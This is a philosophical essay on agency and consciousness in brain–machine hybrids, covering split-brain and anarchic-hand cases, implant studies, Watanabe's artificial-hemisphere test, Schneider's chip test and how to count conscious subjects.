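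An anarchic hand mostly grabs whatever is nearby or uses objects in the ordinary way, so a common explanation is that damage to the frontal lobes has removed a restraint on habitual movements. If that is right, the hand took the fish bones out of habit, and neither the patient nor a second agent wanted them. Unbuttoning a shirt is slightly better evidence of a second agent, because it opposes what the other hand is doing, though seeing a half-buttoned shirt could also trigger the habit of unbuttoning it. The conflict isn't always between the hands. Nishikawa and colleagues reported in 2001 on patients with callosal damage who set out to do something with their whole body and were stopped by a contrary intention, which sounds more like indecision in one person than a conflict between two.

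Most split-brain patients act as one agent nearly all the time. Part of the reason may be that their hemispheres take turns controlling behaviour. In 1976 Jerre Levy and Colwyn Trevarthen showed patients pictures made of two half-objects, so that each hemisphere saw a different object, and asked them to find a match. The right hemisphere tended to control the answer when patients were asked to match by appearance, and the left when they were asked to match by use. Sometimes the hemisphere less suited to the task took control. So a patient can behave coherently without the hemispheres agreeing.

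The hemispheres also share some control. Elizabeth Franz and colleagues (1996) asked patients to draw a different shape with each hand at the same time. Most people find this hard because each shape distorts the other. The patients did it easily, as if each hemisphere had planned its own shape, but their hands still moved in time with each other.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave a more general reason in 1989. If the two halves of a brain sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done, so they would have to reach a joint decision. In her view, a person is a single agent at any moment because they have to act and have only one body to act with. The same reasoning applies to a hybrid with one body. But it is a reason to expect joint action, which doesn't require a single subject. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose heads are joined, can't walk off in different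 directions, yet hardly anyone doubts that there are two of them.

### When the hand does the opposite

An experimenter can use an implant to create such a conflict. *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of a man whose spinal injury had paralysed his hands. A 96-channel implant recorded from the hand area of his left motor cortex. Software worked out which of four movements he was attempting (opening or closing the hand, bending or straightening the thumb), and a sleeve on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce it. He had been using the system for two years.

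On many trials, the system did the opposite of what he was attempting, such as closing the hand when he tried to open it. After each trial he said whether he had been in control of the movement and how confident he was, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, he saw a virtual hand move on a screen that hid his own. He said he had controlled 94 per cent of the movements that matched his attempt and 5 per cent of those that opposed it. In the second, his real hand moved but he could not see it, and the figures were 98 and 9 per cent. The third combined both kinds of feedback and sometimes made them conflict.

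| What he saw | What he felt | He said he was in control | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended movement | Intended movement | 100% | 84 |
| Opposite movement | Intended movement | 69% | 59 |
| Intended movement | Opposite movement | 52% | 55 |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 8% | 72 |

When the device plainly overrode him, the man usually noticed and disowned the movement, much as people with an anarchic hand do. When sight and touch disagreed, he relied more on touch but was much less sure.

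His motor cortex behaved differently. Before the hand moved, activity there depended on what he was trying to do. Within about half a second of the movement, it depended more on what the hand had done, and the software became more likely to classify his attempt as the opposite movement. A device that inferred his wishes from this area could therefore override him and then treat the changed activity as evidence that he had wanted the result. He still said that he hadn't wanted it, so his judgement presumably drew on activity elsewhere in the brain. An implant that infers what its user wants should ideally not rely on signals that its own actions have just changed.

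These results come from one highly practised man who had lost most of the feeling in his hands. Serino and colleagues acknowledge that he may have learned which skin sensations went with which movement.

The feeling of control can also be a poor guide to who was in control. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the 210 trials on which this man's sight and touch had disagreed. His answers depended partly on a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex. He tended to claim the movement if the rhythm was at one point in its cycle a quarter of a second before the hand moved, and tended not to if it was at the opposite point. The strength of the rhythm made no difference. Bertoni and colleagues think the rhythm carries the brain's prediction of what the movement will be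 like, and they found a related pattern in healthy people who controlled a device through electrodes on the scalp. The rhythm came before the device had done anything, so it can't have been a response to the device carrying out or overriding his intention.

People may also take credit for what software does. *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) reports that people usually felt less in control when what they saw didn't match their decoded brain activity. But when the mismatch corrected an action they were controlling badly, they could still feel strongly in control. A person whose implant improved their decisions without their noticing might feel that they had decided well on their own.

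In everyday use, nobody tells the person which movements the device got wrong. Gilbert, in *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, quotes a user whose implant sometimes moves him without a command. The user finds this jarring because he can't tell whose mistake it was: "Did the computer mess something up?" Such a movement needn't mean that the implant favoured any action. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, note that brain-controlled devices are harder to control than a limb, are more tiring to use and give poorer feedback, and any of these might make people feel less like the author of what happens.

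### Taking an implant's advice

Some implants leave every decision to the patient. In an Australian trial, surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in fifteen people with epilepsy, and software learned to recognise the activity that came before each person's seizures. A handheld device then warned the person with lights and sounds, so they could take medication or get somewhere safe. The implant didn't stimulate the brain, so it is a hybrid only in a loose sense.

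For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients. Four said the implant gave them more confidence or control. One man felt able to do what he wanted, including playing cricket. Another patient ignored the warnings and "just kept on doing my own thing".

Patient 6 said the implant was "like an alien at first", but over time "it became me". She slept better, baked and bathed safely, and made decisions without worrying about what might happen next. Patient 3 had the opposite experience with the same device. She had never thought of herself as epileptic, and now, she said, the device was "always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control over what she was going to do and became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

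Patient 3 could have ignored every warning, so being able to make the final decision clearly isn't enough to make someone feel in control. The implant itself may not have caused her distress, since a doctor who phoned several times a day to say that a seizure was likely might have upset her just as much.

Of these people, Patient 6 comes closest to saying that she and her device were one subject. *Consent in flux* describes a distinction that the philosophers Aas and Wasserman draw between a device used as an external tool and one that has become part of an extended body. According to the article, a device may become part of the extended body when it is closely integrated with the user's functions, is under direct voluntary control and provides sensory feedback. Patient 6's implant gave advice and carried out no commands, so by that standard it ought to have felt like a tool. She may have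 meant that she had become a different sort of person, as people sometimes say after a career or a marriage has changed them. That can be true and important even if the hardware had no part in her experience.

Rita Leggett's attachment to her seizure-warning implant helps explain why removal can be so painful. Tubig and Gilbert (2023) report in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again* that the implant worked well until the trial ran out of money and ended. She and her husband tried to buy the device, but nobody could have maintained it. "The device and I were one," she said afterwards. Tubig and Gilbert also interviewed a paralysed man with an implant that moved his arm. He had known from the start that he wouldn't keep it, but he thought losing it would be almost as traumatic as another spinal injury for someone who had expected to keep it.

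In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) analyse the case of "patient R", who lost an implant against her will, first on the view that a mind can extend beyond the brain and then on the view that it can't. A BMJ post on a removal case makes the same contrast, suggesting that the implant could have been a constitutive part of the patient's mind or, more cautiously, that some of her abilities depended heavily on it. The cautious view seems to explain the grief well enough, since people also grieve for a lost driving licence if their whole way of life depended on it.

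There is little other evidence. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review of roughly a hundred studies, found only seven that treated identity as an integral part of the discussion.

### When the implant changes what someone wants

A patient can disagree with an implant's warning but may not have that chance with deep brain stimulation, because it acts directly on circuits that affect movement and mood. Older stimulators deliver the same pulses all day. The adaptive versions that regulators in Europe and the United States approved for Parkinson's disease in 2025 adjust the pulses to the patient's brain activity. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) credits them with steadier symptoms and fewer side effects. Doctors set the limits, and the device adjusts the level of stimulation within them from moment to moment. This usually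 causes no conflict, because the patient wants the stiffness and tremor to stop.

Gilbert's talk recalls a case from 1999 in which stimulation went much further. Doctors were testing electrodes in a woman with Parkinson's disease when she began to cry and said she no longer wished to live. Asked why, she said everything was useless and she was fed up with life, but didn't mention the electrode. Her despair lifted less than 90 seconds after the doctors stopped the current, and she remembered all of it.

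Brain stimulation can produce intentions as well as moods, depending on the area stimulated. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex, they told him that he had done it. But in 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during surgery, and these patients reported wanting to move. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved when they hadn't.

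An implant that moved someone's body as Penfield's stimulation did would produce a movement they could disown. If it made them want to move, they would do what they wanted, and neither they nor an observer would see any conflict. So a lack of conflict between a person and an implant is weak evidence that the person is deciding, or that the two decide together. Doctors could turn the implant off and ask the person again what they want, but the answer without stimulation is not obviously more authentic. If someone with severe depression wants to see their friends only while the implant is on, few people would conclude that they really want to stay at home.

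Patients often take this view. Those interviewed for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* didn't feel estranged by their stimulators, and many felt more like the people they had been before the disease. One man cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor corrected him. Gilbert and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far findings from conventional stimulators apply to devices that respond to the brain. If an adaptive device affected motivation, a patient's wishes might shift from hour to hour on a schedule neither patient nor doctor had chosen.

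### Two hundred robots and a field of flowers

None of these implants weighs up reasons or forms plans, so none favours an action the way a person does. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) imagine a system with many parts that do, based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. There would be one mind if Aleph did all the thinking and the robots were only its cameras and limbs, and 200 if the robots did all the thinking and Aleph only passed on messages. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that the number of minds may be indeterminate between these extremes, where Aleph and each robot do a good deal of processing and the links are fast and direct.

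Platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen of its robots judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Later, a robot and Aleph favour picking different flowers. The table gives the rules that Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest for settling such disagreements.

| Rule | What the parts favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 16 robots: 50% blue; 4 robots: 70% blue | 50% blue |
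| Weighted average | The same | 54% blue |
| Graded credence | The same | 80% confidence in "50% blue", 20% in "70% blue" |
| Strength of plan | Robot: Flower 1, strength 3.4; Aleph: Flower 2, strength 2.6 | Flower 1 |
| Compromise ranking | Robot: 1, then 3, 4, 2; Aleph: 2, then 3, 4, 1 | Flower 3 |

The weighted average counts each judgement in proportion to the number of robots that made it:

0.50 × 16/20 + 0.70 × 4/20 = 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.54

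No robot judged that 54 per cent of the flowers were blue, and anyone who saw only the result would not know that the robots had disagreed. With graded credence, Aleph's expected figure is also 54 per cent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70), but Aleph keeps a record of both judgements and how much support each had.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson don't give a formula for the compromise ranking, but one that fits awards three points for a first choice, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last. Flower 3 then gets four points, Flowers 1 and 2 get three each, and Flower 4 gets two. The robot and Aleph each get their second choice.

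The strength rule selects the stronger plan, wherever it came from. If Aleph's plan had been stronger, the robot would have picked Flower 2. The rule works only if 3.4 means the same for the robot as it does for Aleph, and only if both report their strengths honestly. Aleph could have won by reporting 4 instead of 2.6, and two agents with separate interests would sometimes have a reason to exaggerate like this. It is hard to see what one part of a single agent would gain by it, so a hybrid whose parts exaggerated to each other would look more like two agents. Honest reporting wouldn't prove that the hybrid was a single agent, because separate agents can be honest too.

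Aleph then sends its conclusion back. Suppose it has settled on 50 per cent. The four dissenting robots might drop their own judgement, move to 60 per cent, or hold both figures with equal confidence. If they all give way, the disagreement ends. Otherwise, the system acts on one view while some of its parts hold another. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that a larger mind made up of the robots and Aleph might represent this split within itself, and perhaps feel it as ambivalence. People often act while ambivalent. Someone who takes a job in another city while half wanting to stay is still one person, partly because they know about both wishes and can weigh them against each other. The man with the shirt, or at least the part of him that spoke, couldn't do that.

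### Does an outside arbiter make one subject?

Aleph settles disagreements and also has judgements and plans of its own. A 2026 framework by Barros and colleagues, which divides work between a culture of living neurons and an AI system, separates these roles. A component called the orchestrator assigns tasks, passes signals between the two sides, combines their results when necessary, and can delay or stop an exchange that reaches a safety limit. It does none of the tasks itself and doesn't learn.

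A system counts as "biological-hybrid intelligence" only if the neurons' activity changes the AI's model or policy, the AI influences the neurons, and both measurably adapt as a result. DishBrain, the neuron culture that played Pong, apparently doesn't qualify, because the neurons adapted but the game didn't. The orchestrator could run a qualifying system in any of three modes.

- In adversarial mode, the two sides compete. The AI might generate patterns of stimulation that the neurons have to adapt to, then use their responses to make harder ones.
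- In collaborative mode, they divide the work. In one proposed example, neurons that control a robot respond to touch and slipping wheels, while the AI keeps a map, avoids collisions and chooses the next movement.
- In codependent mode, neither can finish without the other. An AI searching for a treatment might choose a drug and dose, try them on a small laboratory-grown model of the patient's disease, and need its response before choosing again.

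These proposals concern task performance, not consciousness, and Barros and colleagues report no experiments with them. The framework still helps to separate influencing a decision from making it, and depending on each other from being unified. In the robot example, the AI chooses the movement and the orchestrator can stop an exchange, so the neurons affect the decision but never make it. Parts of a system can also depend on each other without being unified, just as a pilot and an air traffic controller are two separate people even when they need each other to land a plane in fog.

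The same goes for arbitration. Two neighbours who accept a judge's ruling about a fence don't merge with each other or with the judge. If two centres of experience are joined only by a component that decides whose plan goes ahead, there seems to be no more reason to think that they share a perspective than that the neighbours do.

However, an ordinary brain may also contain an arbiter. Peter Redgrave and colleagues argued in 1999 that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a central switch that gives one of several competing systems control of the body. Few people would conclude from this that a person is a group of separate minds. A defender of the orchestrator could say that it does the same job using electronics.

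The orchestrator is partly comparable to the basal ganglia, but the basal ganglia also learn from the outcome of each choice, and their connections with the cortex affect which plans the cortex generates next time. The orchestrator applies a fixed policy from outside, and engineers could replace it with another that followed the same policy without changing the neurons or the AI. So whatever unifies experience in a living brain is probably more than a switch, though this doesn't show that the basal ganglia unify it.

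Theories of consciousness disagree about whether an orchestrator could make a brain and its implant one subject. Under global workspace theory, an orchestrator that chose between the competing actions and made its choice widely available to processes on both sides would come close to being a workspace, so there might be one subject. Under integrated information theory, there would probably be two, because signals passing through a conventional digital orchestrator add nothing to the integration of the systems it connects. Carol Rovane's view of what makes one person also counts against unity if the orchestrator imposes consistency on parts that have no commitment to being consistent.

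The information the arbiter passes on may matter more than its location. Suppose an artificial hemisphere favours crossing the road and the living one favours waiting. If the arbiter sends them only its decision, the overruled hemisphere learns the outcome but not the reasons for it. If the arbiter also lets the living hemisphere use the artificial one's view of an empty road, and the artificial one use the sound of a car that only the living one has heard, either may switch. Both could then favour waiting for the same reason, and the arbiter would have no conflict to resolve.

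## Could anyone find out whether the artificial part shares the experience?

Suppose the two hemispheres at the roadside have exchanged everything they know, and both favour waiting. An onlooker sees one careful person, but cannot tell from this behaviour whether the artificial hemisphere experiences the road at all or, if it does, whether it shares the experience with the living one. Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist in Tokyo, thinks the only way to find out is for someone to connect the machine to their own brain and see what it is like.

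In an interview by Tada (2022) for the official Dragon Ball website, Watanabe points out that a digital camera can detect a face and focus on it, as a brain can, but only the brain's processing comes with an experience of seeing. Examining brain tissue doesn't reveal that experience either, because a slice under a microscope looks like only a circuit. According to his laboratory's page at the University of Tokyo, subjectivity is the only method left.

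In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) argues that all science rests on natural laws, so a science of consciousness can have laws that link neural activity to experience. To test such laws, he wants to build machines that follow them and check whether the machines are conscious. Without such a check, he thinks, researchers would be like engineers trying to develop an aeroplane on the Moon, where there is no air to fly a prototype in.

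### Replacing half the brain

Watanabe's test has five main steps.

1. Engineers build an artificial hemisphere based on some hypothesis about what makes vision conscious. Watanabe's candidate is a large network of simulated neurons that communicate in spikes. Its initial wiring would come from microscope images of a dead person's brain, and training would set the strength of each connection.
2. They check that the network recognises objects and that its activity is noisy in the way a mammal's brain activity is.
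3. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles that also join the hemispheres, the anterior and posterior commissures. They insert a flat chip with electrodes on both sides and a coating of living tissue, so that the cut fibres can grow onto it.
4. The chip links one living hemisphere to the artificial one, which takes over the other half of the visual field.
5. The person says whether they see both halves as a single view.

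If they do, Watanabe concludes that consciousness has arisen in the artificial hemisphere and has joined the consciousness of the living one, according to OIST's announcement of one of his lectures (*Career Exploration*, 2020).

Both conclusions depend on his premise that each hemisphere produces the experience of its own half of the view and the two experiences somehow combine. He calls this equal arrangement "master-master". If one hemisphere instead only sent data to the other, a device with no experience could replace it and the person would still see everything.

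Watanabe takes the premise from Roger Sperry's work on split-brain patients, but researchers still disagree about whether those patients have two perspectives. Even if they do, each hemisphere might have become a separate centre of experience only when surgeons cut the connection.

People who lose a hemisphere usually can't see the opposite half of their visual field, but this is weak evidence for the premise. The remaining hemisphere receives almost no signals about that half, so its failure shows little about what it could do if it received them. In 2009 Lars Muckli and colleagues described a girl whose right hemisphere had stopped developing before birth. Fibres from her eye had rerouted to her left hemisphere, which contained maps of both halves of the visual field. One living hemisphere can therefore provide a whole view, at least if it has the signals from the start. An adult's brain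 is less flexible, but the living hemisphere might still learn to process more of the visual field over time, so the test would be more informative soon after the operation than years later.

### Why an ordinary implant won't do

In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues stimulated a blind patient's visual cortex through 96 electrodes, and the patient reported simple visual experiences. As with a retinal chip, the living brain could have produced the whole experience, so the report is not evidence that the implant experienced anything.

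Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, argues that a link modelled on the natural connections between hemispheres would be different. He relies on what he calls a widely believed assumption about those connections and about neurons whose responses stay the same when a stimulus varies. His reasoning is presumably that the early visual areas, which handle fine detail, exchange signals mainly about a narrow strip down the middle of the view, while later areas have wider connections but many of their neurons respond to a chair in much the same way wherever it is. On this reasoning, the living hemisphere could learn from the later areas that there is a chair on the left without receiving anything like a picture of it. If the person sees the chair's outline and the grain of its wood, then the living hemisphere can't have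 produced that experience by itself.

Watanabe also has a practical objection to ordinary electrodes, which he thinks cannot write precise information into the cortex. In 2009 Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid found that weak stimulation there activates a scattered set of neurons, not just those nearest the electrode. Growing each cut fibre onto its own electrode would avoid this problem.

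### More experience than the signals carry

Watanabe suggests a strict test of whether the experience arises in the device. Engineers would find two objects that the person can tell apart by sight, even though the signals crossing the interface don't distinguish them. He accepts that this is "clearly violating the law of physics" but believes that something like it happens in everyone's brain, because people see and describe a whole view without each hemisphere sending the other all its visual information.

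If the living hemisphere does the reporting and the object can affect it only through the interface, information theory sets a limit:

I(object; report) ≤ I(object; signals across the interface)

Here I is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing provides about the other. If the signals provide none, the person can only guess which object the device has in view. For the person to be right every time about two equally likely objects, the living hemisphere must receive at least one bit. For the person to be right three times in four, it needs about 0.19 bits. So the person can pass the check only if information about the object reaches the living hemisphere.

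Watanabe hypothesizes that the average of neural activity over time supplies the content of an experience, and that the remaining fluctuations are consciousness itself. The fluctuations are chaotic, so any local change in content affects the activity of the whole system. Nobody could work back from the fluctuations to the change without knowing the initial state of every neuron with infinite precision. He therefore concludes that what passes between the hemispheres isn't information in the normal sense.

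A signal can contain information that nobody has managed to decode, just as an encrypted letter looks random to anyone without the key. If the living hemisphere can use the fluctuations to tell two objects apart, they carry information about the objects, and the living hemisphere might be producing the experience from that information. Watanabe could let the artificial hemisphere answer by moving the left hand, so that no signal had to cross between the hemispheres. But the test would then rely on the device's own report, which it was supposed to avoid.

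Watanabe also proposes an animal experiment that needs no artificial hemisphere. Researchers would cut the connections between an animal's two living hemispheres and replace them with an artificial link that can filter out the fluctuations. The animal would then judge whether things on its left and right match. If it succeeded with the full link and failed with the filter on, Watanabe would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. The result would suggest that fluctuations help the hemispheres work together. But matching tests access unity, and a filter that removed any useful part of the signal could cause the same failure.

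### How far the work has got

Watanabe's work is still theoretical, according to Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*. In that article, he estimates that the hardware could be ready in about a decade if all goes well, but he expects it to be harder to make a simulated network behave like a mammal's brain. He told Tada in 2022 that he hoped to have the interface within 20 years and would experiment on animals first and eventually on himself.

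As of 2026, his publication list at the University of Tokyo includes research on rats and two 2025 conference papers that model a fruit fly's visual system from a map of its wiring. One model reproduced how certain cells respond to movement in a particular direction. Modeling the fly's visual system is a small version of the first step, since a fly's whole brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion. The interface would also need far more channels than current implants have.

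The test is also the middle stage of a plan for uploading a person's mind. Watanabe expects that, once the hemispheres shared experiences, a memory recalled in the living one would also come to mind in the artificial one, which could then store it. *Dystopia Ethics* (Ota, 2024) outlines a Japanese research project from 2024 to 2026 in which Watanabe's group studies what uploading would mean for the identity and continuity of the self. The plan later involves letting the living hemispheres die, which the person's report would do little to justify if it is only weak evidence that the artificial hemisphere is conscious.

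### What else could explain the report?

Suppose the operation has worked, and a woman's artificial hemisphere now handles the left half of what she sees. She looks at a beach and says she sees all of it, with the sea on the left in as much detail as the cliffs on the right.

In Watanabe's explanation, the device experiences the sea and shares that experience with her. But her living hemisphere might be producing the whole view from the signals it receives. It might also be reporting a sea that nobody experiences, just as the half-electronic man in the fading qualia argument went on praising the colours. Or the device might experience the sea as a separate subject while the living hemisphere passes on a description.

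Some controls would narrow these options.

| Control | What it could rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the device off on random trials without telling her | Hope, guesswork and a habit of filling in gaps | Which side produces the experience when the device is on |
| Flash pictures briefly while an eye-tracker checks her gaze | Help from eye movements, which would let the living hemisphere see the picture directly | The same |
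| Measure how much information crosses and compare it with what she can report | Claims to see detail that she can't describe correctly | Where she experiences the detail that does cross, if she does |
| Damage the supposed mechanism of consciousness inside the device | The idea that this mechanism makes no difference to what reaches her | Whether the damage changed an experience or only the signals |
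| Switch the device off and replay signals recorded from it | The idea that her report requires a working artificial hemisphere | Whether the device had experiences when it was working |

The replay is the most damaging to Watanabe's inference. Suppose engineers record everything the artificial hemisphere sends during a quarter of a second in which she sees the beach. They then switch that hemisphere off, return the living one as nearly as possible to its earlier state, and play it the recording. If the states match closely enough, the living hemisphere will do what it did before, and she will report the same sea. If Watanabe replies that her experience of the sea vanishes during the replay even though she still reports it, then her report in the original test was not evidence that the device was conscious either.

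Testing for detail doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the device's half of the view contains twelve random letters. Sending them all would take about 56 bits, at 4.7 bits per letter. If the link carried only 5 bits before each answer, the woman couldn't have received the whole display. But she could still name any single letter an experimenter asked for, because the device could hold all twelve and send the one she needed. She might sincerely say that she saw all the letters clearly, since whenever she checked one, it was there. That claim would also take very little information to produce. Such confidence can be misplaced, as it was in the split-brain patient DDC.

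Accurate answers aren't enough to establish experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to a light while insisting they see nothing, a condition called blindsight. The woman says she does see, which is better evidence, but a device that sends the right signals to her living hemisphere may cause her to say so whether or not the device has experiences.

A negative result would be hard to interpret too. If she saw only the cliffs, the device might have no experience, the link might be faulty, or the device might be experiencing the sea without her sharing that experience.

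Watanabe plans to try the test on himself. He would no longer depend on another person's word, but his own conviction that he saw the sea would be no better as evidence than the woman's. If he saw the sea, he would know he was experiencing it, but he couldn't tell by introspection which hemisphere was producing the experience. And if the sea was missing from his experience but his living hemisphere received the same signals, he would be just as convinced that he saw it.

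Watanabe hopes that, soon after surgery, a person whose living and artificial hemispheres are joined by a link that behaves like the natural one will accurately describe both halves of a scene. This would show that an artificial hemisphere can do a living one's part in vision, and it would be strong evidence for access unity. Concluding that the device is conscious also requires the equal-partners premise, which the test can't confirm because the test assumes it.

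### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes replacing far less of the brain at once. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, she imagines someone who could upgrade their mind with a microchip in a part of the brain that underlies conscious experience. Doctors temporarily suppress the tissue there and let the chip take over while the person introspects. If the person reports that some of their experience has gone, the doctors stop. Otherwise, they move on to the next part. According to Schneider, someone who ends up with a wholly artificial brain and notices no loss has good reason to believe that the chips support consciousness.

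Schneider wants such a test because she thinks silicon might be the wrong material for consciousness. Carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter for life, so they might also differ in ways that matter for consciousness. She also notes that much skilled human processing is unconscious, so a chip might do a job well without any experience. She wouldn't trust someone who had replaced their whole brain at once and said they were still conscious, but she would trust someone who had lost only a small part of their brain, because consciousness probably depends on many parts and wouldn't disappear all at once.

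If a chip fails, the cause might be an engineering mistake rather than the silicon itself. Only a long series of failures would suggest that the material was to blame. Schneider also accepts that someone could design a sham chip that sends the rest of the brain false signals that all is well, though she thinks this would be difficult and unlikely.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that honest chips would cause the same problem. They label the original person r₀, the person with a wholly artificial brain rₙ, and the stages in between rᵢ. Schneider distrusts rₙ's reports of being conscious but trusts those of each rᵢ, including the late ones that are almost identical to rₙ. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't justify this difference, since a gradual change can lead people into error more easily than a sudden one.

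Their main example is a brain with a module for introspection. To find out whether the person feels thirsty, the module sends a query to region B, which normally hosts the experience of thirst. Doctors then suppress region B and a chip takes over its function. If the chip works properly, it returns the same signal that the tissue would have returned, so the person concludes that they still feel thirsty. They would conclude this whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst, because the module receives the same signal either way.

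A sceptic could reply that real introspection can't be wrong, because it contains the experience it is about. But then a person without the experience isn't really introspecting, and the sceptic can't tell which of the rᵢ are really introspecting. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an audience problem. People who think silicon can be conscious don't need the test, and people who doubt it have no good reason to accept its result.

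Watanabe's test has the same problem. In his version a whole living hemisphere does the introspecting, rather than a late rᵢ, but it could still be wrong. The introspection module in the thirst example is also alive, and it goes wrong because it can respond only to the signals it receives. Watanabe's premise does give a reason to think that the living part couldn't produce the experience alone, and Schneider offers no equivalent. Her test has the advantage that doctors can switch back and forth between chip and tissue, but a person who compares the two has to rely on memory, which the chip might have affected.

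Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the chip test. An artificial brain built all at once might imitate a person's behaviour while working quite differently inside, for instance by passing signals forward with hardly any feedback. A chip that replaces one region has to give the right signals to that region's neighbours, so gradual replacement might expose differences invisible from outside. The test would tell something to someone who thinks consciousness depends on organisation at that level, but not to someone who thinks it depends on the chip's physical make-up.

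### Two ways for biology to matter

Watanabe's and Schneider's tests both have a problem when the artificial part sends exactly the right signals. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, show which kinds of biological naturalism this problem affects. They divide the view into two kinds, according to whether it holds that living systems can process information in ways that nothing else can.

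Under Type A, the answer is no. A machine could do all the brain's information processing, but only the living brain would be conscious. An AND gate, which gives an output only when both of its inputs are on, works equally well in wires or water pipes. On one version of Type A, consciousness depends on differences like the one between wires and water, which don't affect the processing.

Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support Type A, because tests of consciousness ultimately depend on what people report or do. If a chip replaces part of a patient's brain and processes information in the same way, the patient will give the same reports and get the same results in every experiment. A supporter of Type A has to say that the patient's consciousness may have changed anyway. The supporter can still accept that Fernández's blind patient experienced the reported flashes of light,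 by saying that the living cortex, not the implant, produced the experience.

On the Type B view, biology matters because of what it does. Living tissue processes information in a way that electronics can't match, and consciousness depends on that processing. If so, a chip's processing must fall short somewhere, and that can show up in behaviour. Supporters still have to identify a feature that only living systems can have and show that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has yet done both for the same feature. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, for example, but nobody has shown that electronics couldn't do the same.

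A digital chip can only approximate the brain's continuous activity, and in a chaotic system small errors grow. Weather is chaotic too, yet digital models capture how hurricanes form, how big they grow and how fast they move. So someone who thinks that continuity matters for consciousness must explain why a similar approximation wouldn't be good enough for a brain. They could predict, for instance, that people will see a picture when the brain's chaotic activity is in one range of states and fail to see it when the activity is in another. Watanabe's filter experiment is roughly this kind of test, though his hypothesis isn't a form of biological naturalism, because he thinks a machine could have the right fluctuations.

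Type B could be tested in a hybrid. Suppose someone claims that conscious vision needs the nitric oxide that neurons release. Researchers could first reduce the gas in living visual cortex and see whether people stopped reporting faint shapes. They could then compare a visual chip that releases the gas with one that doesn't. If people reported normal sight only with the gas, and no electronic substitute worked, Type B would have some support. If a substitute restored the reports, then something else could do the gas's job. Since the evidence at every stage would be people's reports, researchers would learn which features affect what people say they see. They would still have to assume that experience changes along with the reports, as they do when studying ordinary brains.

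### Can an untestable claim be true?

Klatzmann and Doerig concede that Type A could be true. The number of dinosaurs alive at a particular moment was either odd or even, and nobody will ever know which. Likewise, a patient's experience could have disappeared without anyone, including the patient, being able to discover it. Klatzmann and Doerig show that researchers can't build a science on Type A, but that doesn't refute a philosopher such as Ned Block, who thinks that biology contributes something besides function.

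Their argument also counts against anyone who claims to have confirmed that experience survives. If a perfect chip guarantees the same reports, those reports can't show whether it has. A functionalist can say that everyone accepts reports as evidence when the brain is alive, and that applying the same rule to chips is simpler than making an exception. That seems a fair reason to prefer functionalism to Type A, but it rests on simplicity, and patients' reports couldn't strengthen it.

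Only philosophical argument can support Type A. An experiment might find a biological process that people need in order to see, but if removing that process changes what they report, it was affecting the brain's information processing, so the finding supports Type B.

This matters to someone offered an artificial hemisphere, who would sensibly ask earlier patients how they were getting on. If Type B is right and the engineers have left out something important, those patients may have noticed that they can no longer do something, and they can warn others. If Type A is right and the device processes everything as the old tissue did, they will all say the operation was a success.

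## How many subjects are there, and how should their welfare be counted?

A patient who calls her operation a success gives a single report, but more than one subject may be present. Suppose a gull cries over the woman on the beach, whose artificial hemisphere handles the sea on her left while her living one handles the cliffs on her right. If the device has experiences, there are at least five ways to count the subjects.

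| Number of subjects | Who experiences what |
|---|---|
| One | A single subject sees the sea and the cliffs and hears the gull |
| Two | One subject sees the sea and the other sees the cliffs; each has its own experience of the gull |
| Two that overlap | The same, except that they share one token experience of the gull |
| A whole with conscious parts | Besides those two subjects, there is a third, the woman as a whole, who sees the sea and the cliffs together |
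| No determinate number | There is no fact about whether the sights of the sea and the cliffs belong to one subject or two |

In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) observe that people normally assume there is just one conscious individual per animal, though some philosophers question this even for animals without implants.

The difference between the second and third rows is partly a matter of how "subject" is defined. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, define a subject as a bundle of experiences all unified with one another. If the woman's experience were partially unified, with the gull's cry as the shared part, their definition would seem to give two overlapping subjects. Someone who defines a subject as whatever has the experiences could say there was only one.

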